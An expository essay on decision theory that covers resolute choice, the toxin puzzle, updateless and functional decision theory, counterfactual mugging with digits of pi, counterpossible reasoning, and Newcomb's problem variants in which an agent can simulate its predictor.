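Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared resolute choosers with "sophisticated" ones, who foresee that they will abandon a plan and so either never adopt it or pay for a device to hold them to it. In the shop example, two sophisticated partners would each foresee the other's refusal and settle for the $2,000 they expect from court, or they might each pay a lawyer $500 to hold signed release forms and keep $4,500 of the $5,000. Two resolute partners would adopt the plan, carry it out and keep the whole $5,000. McClennen argued that the resolute partners satisfy their preferences better than sophisticated partners with the same preferences. Unlike Gauthier's later test, this argument gives Ana a reason to sign even though the gamble has gone against her, provided that a plan can bind her merely because it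 was the best one available when she adopted it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether you can intend to do something that you will have no reason to do when the time comes. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you pass, the money will be in your account by morning, before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you then change your mind. You may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink or have someone hypnotise you.

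You have an excellent reason to form the intention to drink but, once the money has arrived, no apparent reason to drink. Kavka concluded that you can't win the million simply by deciding to, because you can't intend to do something that you expect to have no reason to do when the time comes. On his view, intentions depend on reasons for the act, not on rewards for having the intention.

The puzzle removes everything else that might justify keeping to a plan. Nobody will suffer if you don't drink, and you will have learned nothing since midnight that makes your earlier judgment more trustworthy than your present one, so Moore's considerations would give you no reason to drink. Resolute choosers drink, and drinking is also rational under either version of Gauthier's view, because a rich person with a stomach ache is better off than a healthy one who never got the million. People who reason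 this way can also form the intention honestly, because they expect to act on it. For Parfit, the most you could show is that it would be rational to make yourself into someone who drinks. The puzzle is an easier test than Ana's case because the drinker comes out far ahead, but a harder one because nobody is relying on the drinker's word.

### Was there ever a second choice?

Parfit, Gauthier and McClennen all describe an agent who adopts a disposition or a plan at one moment and acts at a later one. An updateless theorist replies that Ana only ever chose a policy, and merely learns from the award which part of it applies. If she now decides not to sign, then refusing after a loss was her policy all along, and a perceptive Ben would have seen that.

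The reply depends on Ben being perceptive. If Ana can pass for somebody who would sign, her best policy is to seem willing and then refuse, which is worth $6,000. Suppose Ben always recognises a sincere partner, but spots an insincere one with probability d and then refuses to sign if he loses. The insincere policy is worth 6,000 − 4,000d dollars, so sincerity is better if d is above one quarter. A similar condition applies to the toxin. If the scanner detects what you will really do, the updateless agent adopts the policy of drinking and collects the million. If it detected only a feeling of resolve that did not affect what you did the next day, the best policy would be to feel resolved and not drink.

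The former slave on the island also had the best policy available, given how unlikely the master was to forget. An updateless theorist therefore has to endorse the refusal that killed him, while someone who holds Gauthier's later view does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, in 2017 as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. Like Dai's updateless algorithm, an FDT agent counts the effects of its output on anyone who has predicted it. Critics of FDT have built a still more extreme case.

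The philosopher William MacAskill devised the bomb example as an objection, and a later version specifies the prediction more exactly. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. A long-dead predictor forecast which box you would take if you saw a bomb in the left one. If it forecast that you would take the right box, it put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise it left that box empty. The right box contains a harmless glitter bomb that will take you hours to clean up. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You see a live bomb in the left box, and you will burn to death if you take that box.

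FDT implies that you should take the left box. Suppose the cleaning is as bad for you as losing $100. A policy of taking the right box almost certainly costs you the equivalent of $100. A policy of taking the left box loses you nothing unless the predictor errs, so it is better unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. But you can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that when you are certain of each option's outcome, you should choose the best one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the FDT paper for a journal, called the theory's verdict insane. Defenders answer, correctly, that people with the left-box policy almost never face a bomb, but this doesn't help someone who already faces one.

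### FDT as a theory of commitment

One way out of the impasse is to treat FDT as a theory of commitment rather than of rational action. Suppose a near-perfect predictor threatens to publish something mildly embarrassing unless you pay $100, and would not have made the threat if it had expected you to refuse. Causal theorists, evidential theorists and FDT's defenders all agree that you should bind yourself beforehand to refuse if you can. You will face other situations like this and can't foresee them all, so you might make one general commitment now, to do in any situation whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. FDT would then be the study of what this commitment covers. Decision theory would still be about which choice is rational, while "commitment theory" would be about when to hold your future self to an irrational one.

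The bomb example was meant to refute FDT, but it supports reading it in this way. Somebody who has made the general commitment sees the bomb, is terrified, and wishes they could take the glitter. They take the left box because they would have bound themselves to this policy to avoid the cleaning, and they have had terrible luck. They don't tell themselves that taking it will change the past or help countless other versions of themselves. We can imagine a person doing this out of loyalty to an earlier self, much as people have died to keep an oath. That makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the person should have made such a sweeping commitment. They could have made an exception for visible bombs and accepted a few hours' cleaning.

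The commitment can also come too late to influence the forecast, if the predictor studied you before you made it. The proposal's answer is that nobody has yet predicted people accurately enough for this to matter. Also, "what it would have been good to have bound yourself to" has to mean good given some earlier state of knowledge. For Ana, this is clearly what she knew before the award. In the bomb example, there may never have been a moment when you knew about the boxes but had not yet seen the bomb, so the earlier self you are loyal to may never have existed. The same question arises for an agent asked to pay after losing a coin toss that it never knew was taking place. The proposal's author thinks that the reading ultimately fails, because defending the left box as the *correct* choice requires taking a position on whether one can control the past.

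### Where the two sides disagree

Parfit and the updateless theorist agree about nearly everything in Ana's situation. Both can say that she did well to become somebody who signs, and that signing now costs her an expected $2,000. Their results don't contradict each other, because Parfit evaluates the act of signing by what Ana knows when she signs, while the updateless theorist evaluates her policy by what she knew before the award.

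The real disagreement is over whether the best policy, plan or disposition determines which act is rational. Gauthier and McClennen say it does, within their different limits, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares when they present FDT as a rival theory of choice. This is a claim about what rationality requires of Ana's act, and Parfit denies it. The commitment reading does not include this claim, so someone who accepts that reading can agree with Parfit that taking the left box is irrational and still take it.

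Parfit would question whether people can reliably go through with acts they consider irrational, as commitment theory asks them to. He assumed that people can't become trustworthy unless they believe that keeping costly promises is rational, and that others won't trust them unless they are known to believe it. Commitment theory needs this assumption to be false. Whether it is false is a psychological question, and Ben's money depends on the answer. If Parfit is right and Ana has been persuaded that signing would be a mistake, she won't sign, and Ben should have gone to court.

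## A debt decided by a digit of pi

Ana agreed to the arbitration before she lost, but in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), you hear about the gamble only after losing it. Omega, the reliable predictor from the donation example, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given you $1,000, provided it predicted that you would pay $100 on heads. The coin landed heads, so Omega asks you for $100. Omega never lies, you will never meet it again, and paying gets you nothing.

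Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. In Nesov's version, you are asked to pay on tails and the reward is $10,000, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. He noted that someone who knew about the game in advance could arrange to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they refused, but you had no such chance. He also asked readers to assume that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch of the universe, so you can't console yourself that another version of you is collecting the prize.

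As in Parfit's hitchhiker, the updateless agent pays, and the causal and evidential theorists refuse. But the hitchhiker's policy of paying saved his life, while yours would leave you $100 poorer than if you had never adopted it. You would therefore fail Gauthier's later test, as Ana did.

A commenter on the post suggested a more everyday version. A lottery van comes to your house while you are out, with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour buys one for you for $100, but it loses, and he asks you to repay him. Some readers thought you owed him the $100. Others objected that your neighbour, unlike Omega, is someone you will have to deal with again, and that he might have given you the winnings whether or not you were the sort of person who would repay him.

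In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the opposite result. A policy of paying therefore always earns $9,900, compared with nothing for refusing. But the better policy also depends on which other predictors you might meet, and it is just as easy to imagine one that gives $1,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If you meet this predictor with probability q and Omega otherwise, then with the original stakes, paying is worth 450(1 − q) dollars on average and refusing is worth 1,000q, so paying is better only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%. Once you have met Omega, you know which predictor you are dealing with, but this doesn't change an updateless agent's decision, because it chooses its policy by the probabilities it had before the meeting.

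### Arithmetic in place of a coin

Later in 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega now tells you that it has worked out the 10,000th decimal digit, which is an 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you the prize, on the same condition as before. If you couldn't calculate the digit beforehand, you would have given even and odd equal probability, so the policy of paying would have looked as good as it did with the coin.

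Once you have checked Omega's calculation, paying is harder to defend than it would be after a coin toss, because the coin could have landed the other way but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been odd. A LessWrong post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), compares paying to being asked for money because 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who pays seems to be refusing to believe arithmetic, since a policy of paying earns money only in a world where arithmetic gives a different answer.

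The post nevertheless gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program to play the game in its place. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit, and the AI will receive whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on unknown digits at all will accept, and its program must then pay even when the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. So if an agent should always do what it would have programmed a successor to do, it must keep acting on its original uncertainty about logic, which the post calls a "logical prior".

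Abram Demski reached a similar conclusion in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015) by considering a series of bets. Omega can offer Sandy bets on digits of pi that neither of them can predict better than chance, at odds that favour Sandy. Nothing forces Sandy to pay when she loses, but Omega can predict whether she will. For bets on coins, Sandy chooses her policy using her prior, so she pays when she loses. But if she loses a bet on a digit, she can prove that she could never have won it. Paying then looks like a pure loss, so she keeps the money. Omega foresees this and never offers her the bets.

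Demski acknowledged two weaknesses in the example. He had not fully specified how Sandy makes decisions, and Omega must already have some way of judging what she would do if she lost, which might build the conclusion into the example. He thought a more general argument about consistency over time could answer both points. He proposed treating logical discoveries the way an updateless agent treats observations. The agent would choose a policy for how to act after each potential discovery, including those that are in fact impossible.

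The main objection to this is that an agent learns different things from observations and proofs. A commenter on the 2012 post pointed out that an updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When it sees heads, it learns which of these worlds it is in, and the tails worlds still count when it evaluates its policy. When it calculates a digit of pi, it learns which worlds belonged in the collection to begin with. On this view, someone who loses a coin toss pays for the sake of a possible world, but no such world exists for someone who loses on a digit of pi.

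The two kinds of discovery can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter imagined a safe that contains some fact about the world and has a combination you can find by solving a mathematical problem. Your ignorance of what is in the safe then feels exactly like your ignorance of the solution. If the safe contains the result of a coin toss, you seem to have both kinds of ignorance.

Those who would pay have to say how much of its knowledge of arithmetic an agent should disregard. In Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, one agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega has given one of them control of the universe according to the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, so the paperclip agent controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it had been even, the staple agent would have controlled a universe that could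 produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple agent now asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed that the winner should hand the universe to the loser, since each would then have had an even chance of 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

Dai asks whether the paperclip agent, if it has to honour this imaginary deal, must also honour deals it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. One commenter observed that once both agents know who has lost, the loser has nothing to bargain with. Knowing the digit therefore seems to make the game worth less to both agents, whatever the digit is.

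*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests a compromise. An agent offered an ordinary bet on a digit should calculate the digit and bet on the right answer, but when Omega asks it to pay, it should decide as if it were as uncertain about the digit as its designers were, even if it now knows the answer. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it can respond to each discovery in the way its earlier self would have wanted.

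Martín Soto, who has written about these problems on the Alignment Forum, replied that the earlier self still has to decide which discoveries may affect later choices. It knows less than the later self, so it may decide badly. One of his readers preferred to update on calculations but not on observations, and to accept losing money in deals that depend on a digit of pi, because such deals should be rare.

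Nobody in these discussions offers a convincing rule for how far back an agent should go. A contract avoids much of the difficulty because the parties commit to it at a particular time. They should judge it by what they knew when they signed, so neither has to ask what it would have agreed to before it learned that 1 + 1 = 2. But if they think for too long before signing, they may work out the digit, and then one of them may no longer want to sign.

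### How much the parties can know before they sign

In the payment contract, a program names A or B, and the agent it names pays 4 so that the other gains 10. Suppose, in another constructed example, that both agents think about the program before signing and come to believe it will name A with probability p. If both commit, A expects 10(1 − p) − 4p = 10 − 14p, and B expects 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4. A will sign only if p is below 5/7, and B only if p is above 2/7.

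| Probability that the program names A | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | −4 | 10 |

The two expectations always add up to 6. Thinking longer doesn't reduce the contract's total value, but it can shift so much of that value to one side that the other refuses to sign. If side payments were possible, B could fix this by paying A to sign. At p = 0.8, for example, a payment of 3 would leave A with an expected 1.8 and B with 4.2. Even if both knew that the program would name A, B could compensate A for paying and still come out ahead. The limits of 2/7 and 5/7 therefore matter most when the parties can't pay each other, for example because they live in regions that have lost contact.

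A might also secretly run the program first and sign only if it names B. If B then signs without looking, B is in the position of a lone committer and expects −2. B should therefore sign only if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that A has looked. This danger is greater with a calculation than with a coin in a sealed box, because A can run the program without leaving evidence such as a broken seal.

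One precaution is to choose a program that is easy to understand but takes a long time to run. A program that calculates a distant digit of pi can be a few lines long, so both parties can see what it does without knowing what it will return. However, it must finish soon enough to settle the debt. Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking the reader for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. Neither party could cheat by calculating that digit in advance, but they would never find out who had to pay.

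Economists know a similar problem from insurance. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose a flood is going to destroy one of two farms, each with a harvest worth 100, and nothing can be done to save it. Both farmers would prefer a certain 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, so they would sign an agreement to split the surviving harvest. A perfect forecast of which farm will flood does no harm if it comes after they sign, but if it comes before, the lucky farmer will refuse to share.

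Early information does more damage to the payment contract than to the farmers' insurance. Insurance only spreads a fixed total more evenly, so farmers who didn't mind risk would lose nothing by hearing the forecast. The payment contract would have made A and B better off by 6 in total, so each loses an expected 3 even if they don't mind risk. Early information is also harder for A and B to avoid, because they produce it themselves by thinking about the program, whereas the farmers can ask the forecaster to wait.

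The limits on p don't apply to agents that are updateless about logic. Two such agents that knew this about each other would sign based on their original probability of one half, even if they had already seen the output. They would have to accept that a logical impossibility can be worth paying for, and Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2 would apply to them.

### Reasoning about outputs that cannot occur

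Before the program has run, A can assign a probability and a response to each possible output. If the program prints "A", A will pay 4, and if it prints "B", A will receive 10. Once the program has printed "A", any statement that begins "if it had printed B" is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so A can conclude both that it would have gained 10 if the program had printed "B" and that it would have lost a million.

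Some counterpossibles nevertheless seem more sensible than others. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the unproven claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if the claim were true, and the description would seem just as sensible if somebody proved the claim false.

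A deterministic agent faces the same difficulty whenever it chooses between actions. Its program will output exactly one action, so it is logically impossible for the agent to take any of the others it considers. Soares and Fallenstein examine two ways to make this kind of reasoning about impossible actions precise.

One approach uses a diagram of what influences what. A causal theorist cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to each option in turn and traces the effects. For twins in a prisoner's dilemma, this method recommends defection. To correct this, we can add a point to the diagram for the algorithm that both twins run, and change that instead of the action, so that both twins' moves change together.

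Nobody knows how to draw such diagrams in general. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even if the opponent's copy were in another programming language or deliberately disguised. It would also have to detect opponents whose moves only correlate with its own. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, and that mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, betraying a cooperator 3 and being betrayed 0. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but an agent that searched only for perfect copies would miss the connection. Even with the right points in the diagram, we couldn't predict what would happen without a rule for how changing one algorithm's output affects others that only correlate with it, such as a rival that works from a rough model of the agent.

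The other approach replaces the diagram with a search for proofs. It treats the whole world as a program that contains the agent and returns an outcome. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, a procedure uses the standard axioms for whole numbers to look for a proof that some action leads to it. The procedure chooses the action in the first proof it finds. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, it finds no proof that either move leads to an outcome of 3, but it does find a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. It doesn't need to find the agent's copies first, because any proof about the outcome has to take them into account.

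This was meant to define a good choice, not to be a practical method, since no computer can always tell whether a proof exists. It also fails if the outcome depends on chance, or if the axioms are too weak to prove what will happen, as can happen when other agents search for proofs about the procedure itself. More surprisingly, it can recommend an action because of a false conditional.

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. We ask the procedure for the best action available to a program that always outputs Low. The procedure starts with the outcome worth 3 and happens to check Med before High. It can prove that the program doesn't output Med, so by the principle of explosion it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. It therefore recommends Med, which would actually lead to the outcome worth 2.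 The proof is valid but useless as advice, because a conditional with a false "if" part is always true in this kind of logic.

The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choice. If the axioms prove that it won't take some action, they also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure will therefore take either that action or another that is proved to lead to the best outcome. If the axioms are sound, it can't take the action they rule out, so it must take one that does lead to the best outcome. If the axioms rule out no action, the false conditionals never arise. This protects an agent reasoning about itself, but the parties to a contract also have to reason about each other. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that proof search was the right way to formalise counterpossibles, and left open whether any satisfactory general method exists.

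The 2013 workshop tried to separate sensible conditionals from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. A spurious proof typically shows what the agent will do and then uses the fact that the agent won't do anything else. A natural proof goes directly from the action to its consequences, so it is usually shorter. The workshop's algorithm samples proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and treats the share that connect an action to an outcome as the probability of that outcome. It represents ignorance about a digit of pi by sampling from several sets of axioms, including one in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even.

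A commenter on the 2012 post had proposed a similar rule, under which Omega would check whether it is easier to prove that you would pay if the digit were even or that you would refuse. Another commenter asked why you should lose the prize just because the digit had a very short proof. This objection may not defeat the rule, since a digit as easy to work out as 1 + 1 is a poor substitute for a coin flip. But under the rule, the answer depends on how hard the fact is to prove, as well as on what you would do.

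Nesov himself suggested that Omega could edit your program. It would find the line that checks whether the digit is odd, replace the true answer with the false one and see whether the edited program pays. This is clear enough if the program contains such a line, but the check might be spread throughout the code or disguised. In the discussion of this idea, someone asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. A person doing long multiplication would get 38. A computer working in binary might never calculate 3 × 3, so Omega would have nothing to edit.

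### Estimates that nobody can check

Soto was interested in how agents could settle disagreements about conditionals of this kind. In his example, A and B are partners who want help from a third algorithm, C. They are considering an action that would be slightly bad for them but might be evidence that C will help. A thinks C will help with probability 0.9 if they act and 0.3 if they don't. B thinks acting makes much less difference. Soto had in mind researchers who disagree about whether serving a distant agent's goals would be evidence that the agent was serving theirs.

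Suppose, for illustration, that acting costs 4, C's help is worth 10, and B's estimates are 0.5 and 0.4. By A's estimates, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. By B's, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 4 = −3. They should act only if acting raises the probability of help by more than 40 percentage points, the same threshold as for committing to the payment contract.

If they act and C helps, this is some evidence for A's 0.9 over B's 0.5. But it doesn't show whether C would have helped if they hadn't acted, and their decision depended on the difference between the two cases. "If we had not acted" is now a counterpossible, so nobody can test A's 0.3 against B's 0.4. If they don't act, they can test only A's 0.3 against B's 0.4.

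They can't settle the argument by working out C's output, because that would end the trade. If they learned that C was going to help, they would have no reason to pay 4 for evidence of it, and if they learned that it wasn't, paying 4 wouldn't change its output. Soto therefore assumes that C is far too complicated for either of them to predict with certainty.

Learning more mathematics won't necessarily make A and B agree. They could eventually agree on every statement that anybody checks and still disagree about conditionals whose "if" parts never come true. Talking may not help either. In another of Soto's examples, Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut", but Bob still has to judge what her program would do if he did, and his rules of thumb may give a different answer from hers.

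Soto's remedy draws on logical induction, a procedure by Garrabrant and colleagues that treats probabilities as prices. It works like a market in which the traders are rules of thumb for betting on mathematical statements. Once a statement is known to be true or false, the bets on it pay out. Traders that predict well become richer and so have more influence on later prices. Traders can also bet on what C will do if A and B act, but if A and B don't act, those bets are cancelled and no trader gains or loses by them.

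Soto suggests that A and B should compare the rules of thumb behind their estimates instead of splitting the difference. They could test these rules on questions that they don't care about but can eventually answer, such as whether two other programs with similar code return the same output. They would then use the rules with the best record to predict C. This amounts to taking the richest traders from A's market and from B's and letting them set a price together. A trader might have become rich only because the others in its market were foolish, so it would be fairer to put all the traders into one market from the beginning and show them everything that either agent has observed, but this would take much more computation.

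The remedy gives A and B a reasonable way to choose between their estimates, but it assumes that rules which work on questions with answers also work on questions that never get one. Soto accepts this and thinks we can't hope for anything better. The traders may also learn too much. The longer they run, the more likely they are to discover what C does, or to become good at judging an alternative only by learning that it is false. A and B also have to pool their rules, which strangers who can't communicate can't do directly. Soto suggests that a merged market might be obvious enough for each of them to think of it separately.

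He was mildly optimistic that highly capable agents would use similar rules, because some rules are clearly good at predicting mathematics. He put the chance that superintelligent AI systems would fail to coordinate because their rules differed at 20%, assuming that they wanted only to coordinate and ignoring other obstacles. One reason he gave for doubt was that, as algorithms become more complicated, the number of conditionals an agent needs opinions about may grow much faster than the number it ever gets to test.

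### Which counterfactuals a contract supplies

Nesov described his contracts in a reply to Soto, where he claimed that logical uncertainty about what a contract will compute captures the relevant counterfactuals. The claim holds once both parties have committed to the payment contract. Their commitments determine who pays under each output, so they need only a probability for each output. Calculating A's expected 10 − 14p doesn't require saying what would have happened if a finished program had returned something else.

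The parties can also check p in a way that Soto's A and B can't check their estimates. Suppose each party to the payment contract is 90% sure that the program will name the other. Each expects 8.6, so both sign eagerly, although at least one of them has badly misjudged the program. When the program runs, they see which name it prints. An agent that keeps making this mistake will keep losing money until its estimates improve.

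An adjudicator needs more than this, because it chooses one instruction by comparing the consequences of several, including those it won't give. Nesov's requirement that the parties follow the contract whatever its result makes the comparison easier, because the adjudicator can assume that A would obey an order to pay and work out what the payment would lead to. It still has to avoid the error of the proof-search procedure in the High, Med and Low example, which concluded that an action would turn out well because nobody was going to take it.

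Nesov's claim doesn't cover the decision to sign. If A and B can't see each other's signatures, A needs to know how much its own commitment raises the probability of B's. That depends on B's algorithm, and A's uncertainty about which name the program will print doesn't help A estimate it. A is in the same position as Soto's two partners. If A signs and then finds that B signed too, A still won't know whether B would have signed anyway.

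## An agent that can compute its predictor's answer

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper, is another puzzle about a predictor. There are two closed boxes. The small one holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the large box if it expected you to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected you to two-box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, adds that the predictor has played hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

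If the forecast is right with probability p, an evidential theorist values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so one-boxing is better when p is above 0.5005. An updateless agent also one-boxes, because a policy of one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the large box. A causal theorist takes both boxes, since their contents are already fixed and the small box adds $1,000 whatever the large one holds. Gary Drescher strengthened this argument by imagining a friend who can see into the large box and will advise you to take both whatever he sees there.

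### More computing power and less money

Drescher also described a version of the puzzle, now known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can run the predictor's entire program, while the predictor can only reason about the agent in general terms. Most people who hear the puzzle instead imagine a predictor far cleverer than themselves.

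Before choosing, the agent runs the predictor's program to find out what is in the large box. If the million is there, nothing the agent does now will remove it, so two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can work this out by the same short argument, without running the agent, so it leaves the large box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the prediction might have one-boxed and won a million.

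The agent's mistake is to stop treating the prediction as dependent on its reasoning, even though the predictor left the box empty because of how the agent reasons.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of the problem alongside a case where the agent succeeds. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent starts with the best outcome and works down, as in the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein examined. It uses the standard axioms for whole numbers and has time for very long proofs. The predictor can only check proofs up to a fixed length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that everything provable from the whole-number axioms is true. The predictor fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will one-box.

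If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by tracing the predictor's program step by step. It then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and two-boxes. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too, and the best result it can prove for any action is the $1,000 from two-boxing, so it still two-boxes. The predictor finds a short proof of all this in set theory.

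A commenter said one could argue that the agent is right to two-box, because its axioms don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing leads to nothing and fails to prove that it leads to a million.

The agent does better if the players swap axioms and time limits. It can no longer trace the predictor's search to the end, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that anything leads to $1,001,000, so it one-boxes. The predictor traces the agent's program and fills the box.

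Extra computing power can be a handicap even in a game that doesn't involve boxes. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game between a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. An agent that simulates the human and then picks its best reply will write 10 minus the human's number. A human who realises this can write 9 and leave the agent with 1.

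### Knowing the prediction without using it

One remedy would be for the agent not to run the predictor. In an early online discussion of Drescher's problem, one participant asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on long proofs would leave it with only $1,000. Another replied that generating such a proof is harmless unless the agent uses it. The agent would succeed if it generated the proof and ignored the result, but the decision procedures under discussion could not do this.

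Nesov's diagnosis is similar. He treats the predictor as the contract, an unusual one because the agent can easily compute its output and do the opposite. The agent may know the output, but it must not use that knowledge when choosing its policy, which here means a response to each possible prediction. Once it has chosen a policy, it can immediately apply it to what it knows. Nesov notes that this turns the problem into transparent Newcomb, a version in which the agent can see into the boxes before choosing.

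The agent has four policies:

| Policy | Result if the large box is full | Result if it is empty | Prediction that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | One-boxing |
| Always two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Two-boxing |
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | Neither |

An agent that uses what it knows will look only at the column for the box's actual state, and no policy beats two-boxing in either column. An agent that sets this knowledge aside will ask which column each policy leads to. A competent predictor will fill the box if the agent always one-boxes and leave it empty if the agent always two-boxes. Under the third policy, either forecast would be correct, and the agent earns a million only if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The fourth policy makes every forecast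 wrong. Slepnev's predictor fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will one-box, so it would leave the box empty, and the agent would take only the empty box and get nothing.

Always one-boxing is therefore the safest way to win the million, but if the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty, the agent has to take the empty box and give up the $1,000. An agent that would take both boxes in that case has the third policy, and depends on the predictor choosing to fill the box.

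Nesov adds that a large agent has a reason to keep this part of its reasoning as simple as a small agent's, so that others can follow it. The predictor can't reproduce everything the agent computes, but it can work with a rule as simple as "one-box, whatever the prediction".

The comparison with a contract is imperfect, because an agent commits to the payment contract by doing what the output requires, while here the best policy is to do the same thing whatever the output, so the prediction doesn't influence the agent. The agent also doesn't risk committing alone, because the predictor responds directly to its policy. Drescher's problem supports Nesov's claim about when an agent should choose its response, but it doesn't help with the case of the strangers, where neither can tell whether the other has committed.

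The agent may also be unable to choose its policy before it computes the prediction. A critic of one proposed solution imagined a version in which the agent gets nothing unless it first writes out a full simulation of the predictor. The proposal's author replied that the agent can settle on one-boxing before it does the simulation, and that the predictor needs to follow the agent only up to the point where it settles. In the critic's harder version, the description of the game is encrypted and the simulation is the key, so the agent already knows the prediction by the time it learns the rules. The author first admitted to having no good answer, then suggested that the agent might not use the simulation when it reasoned about the predictor. Nesov's distinction allows for this, but an agent would still need some way to tell which of its other beliefs it had derived from the simulation.

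### A short computation picks the policy

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski turned the separation into a procedure. It uses the market from logical induction, which generally gives better probabilities the longer it runs. The agent runs the market for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to estimate the expected utility of various policies, which are programs that take a later state of the market and return an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, runs the market for much longer, and takes the action the policy returns for the market's new state.

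The agent can still use what it learns later. One policy it can choose is to take whichever action looks best by the later probabilities, which would work well for deciding whether to cut hay. It can use the short computation to choose a different policy when somebody is likely to respond to how it uses its knowledge.

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the predictor runs the same market as the agent, for longer than the agent takes to pick its policy but not for as long as the agent's full run. The predictor can therefore repeat the agent's choice of policy and respond to it, so the agent does best with a policy of one-boxing. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent should always one-box. But if the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the agent can one-box slightly more than 95% of the time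 and take both boxes otherwise, earning nearly $50 extra on average.

An agent using this procedure doesn't give in to everyone who can predict it. In another of Demski's cases, a predictor sends a letter demanding money if either a rare disaster has struck or the agent will pay when it gets the letter, but not both. A policy of paying changes the cases in which the letter arrives, but it doesn't make the disaster less likely. The agent can work this out with the short computation, so it refuses to pay.

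### How long the first computation should run

Suppose the predictor has time for 1,000 steps and the agent for a million. If the agent picks its policy within 500 steps, it can't have run the predictor to the end, and the predictor has time to repeat the choice. If the agent takes 5,000 steps, it may already know what is in the box when it picks the policy, and would then again be comparing $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. The predictor also can't repeat a choice that takes that long. An agent that expects to meet several predictors has to choose quickly enough for the weakest one it wants to be predicted by.

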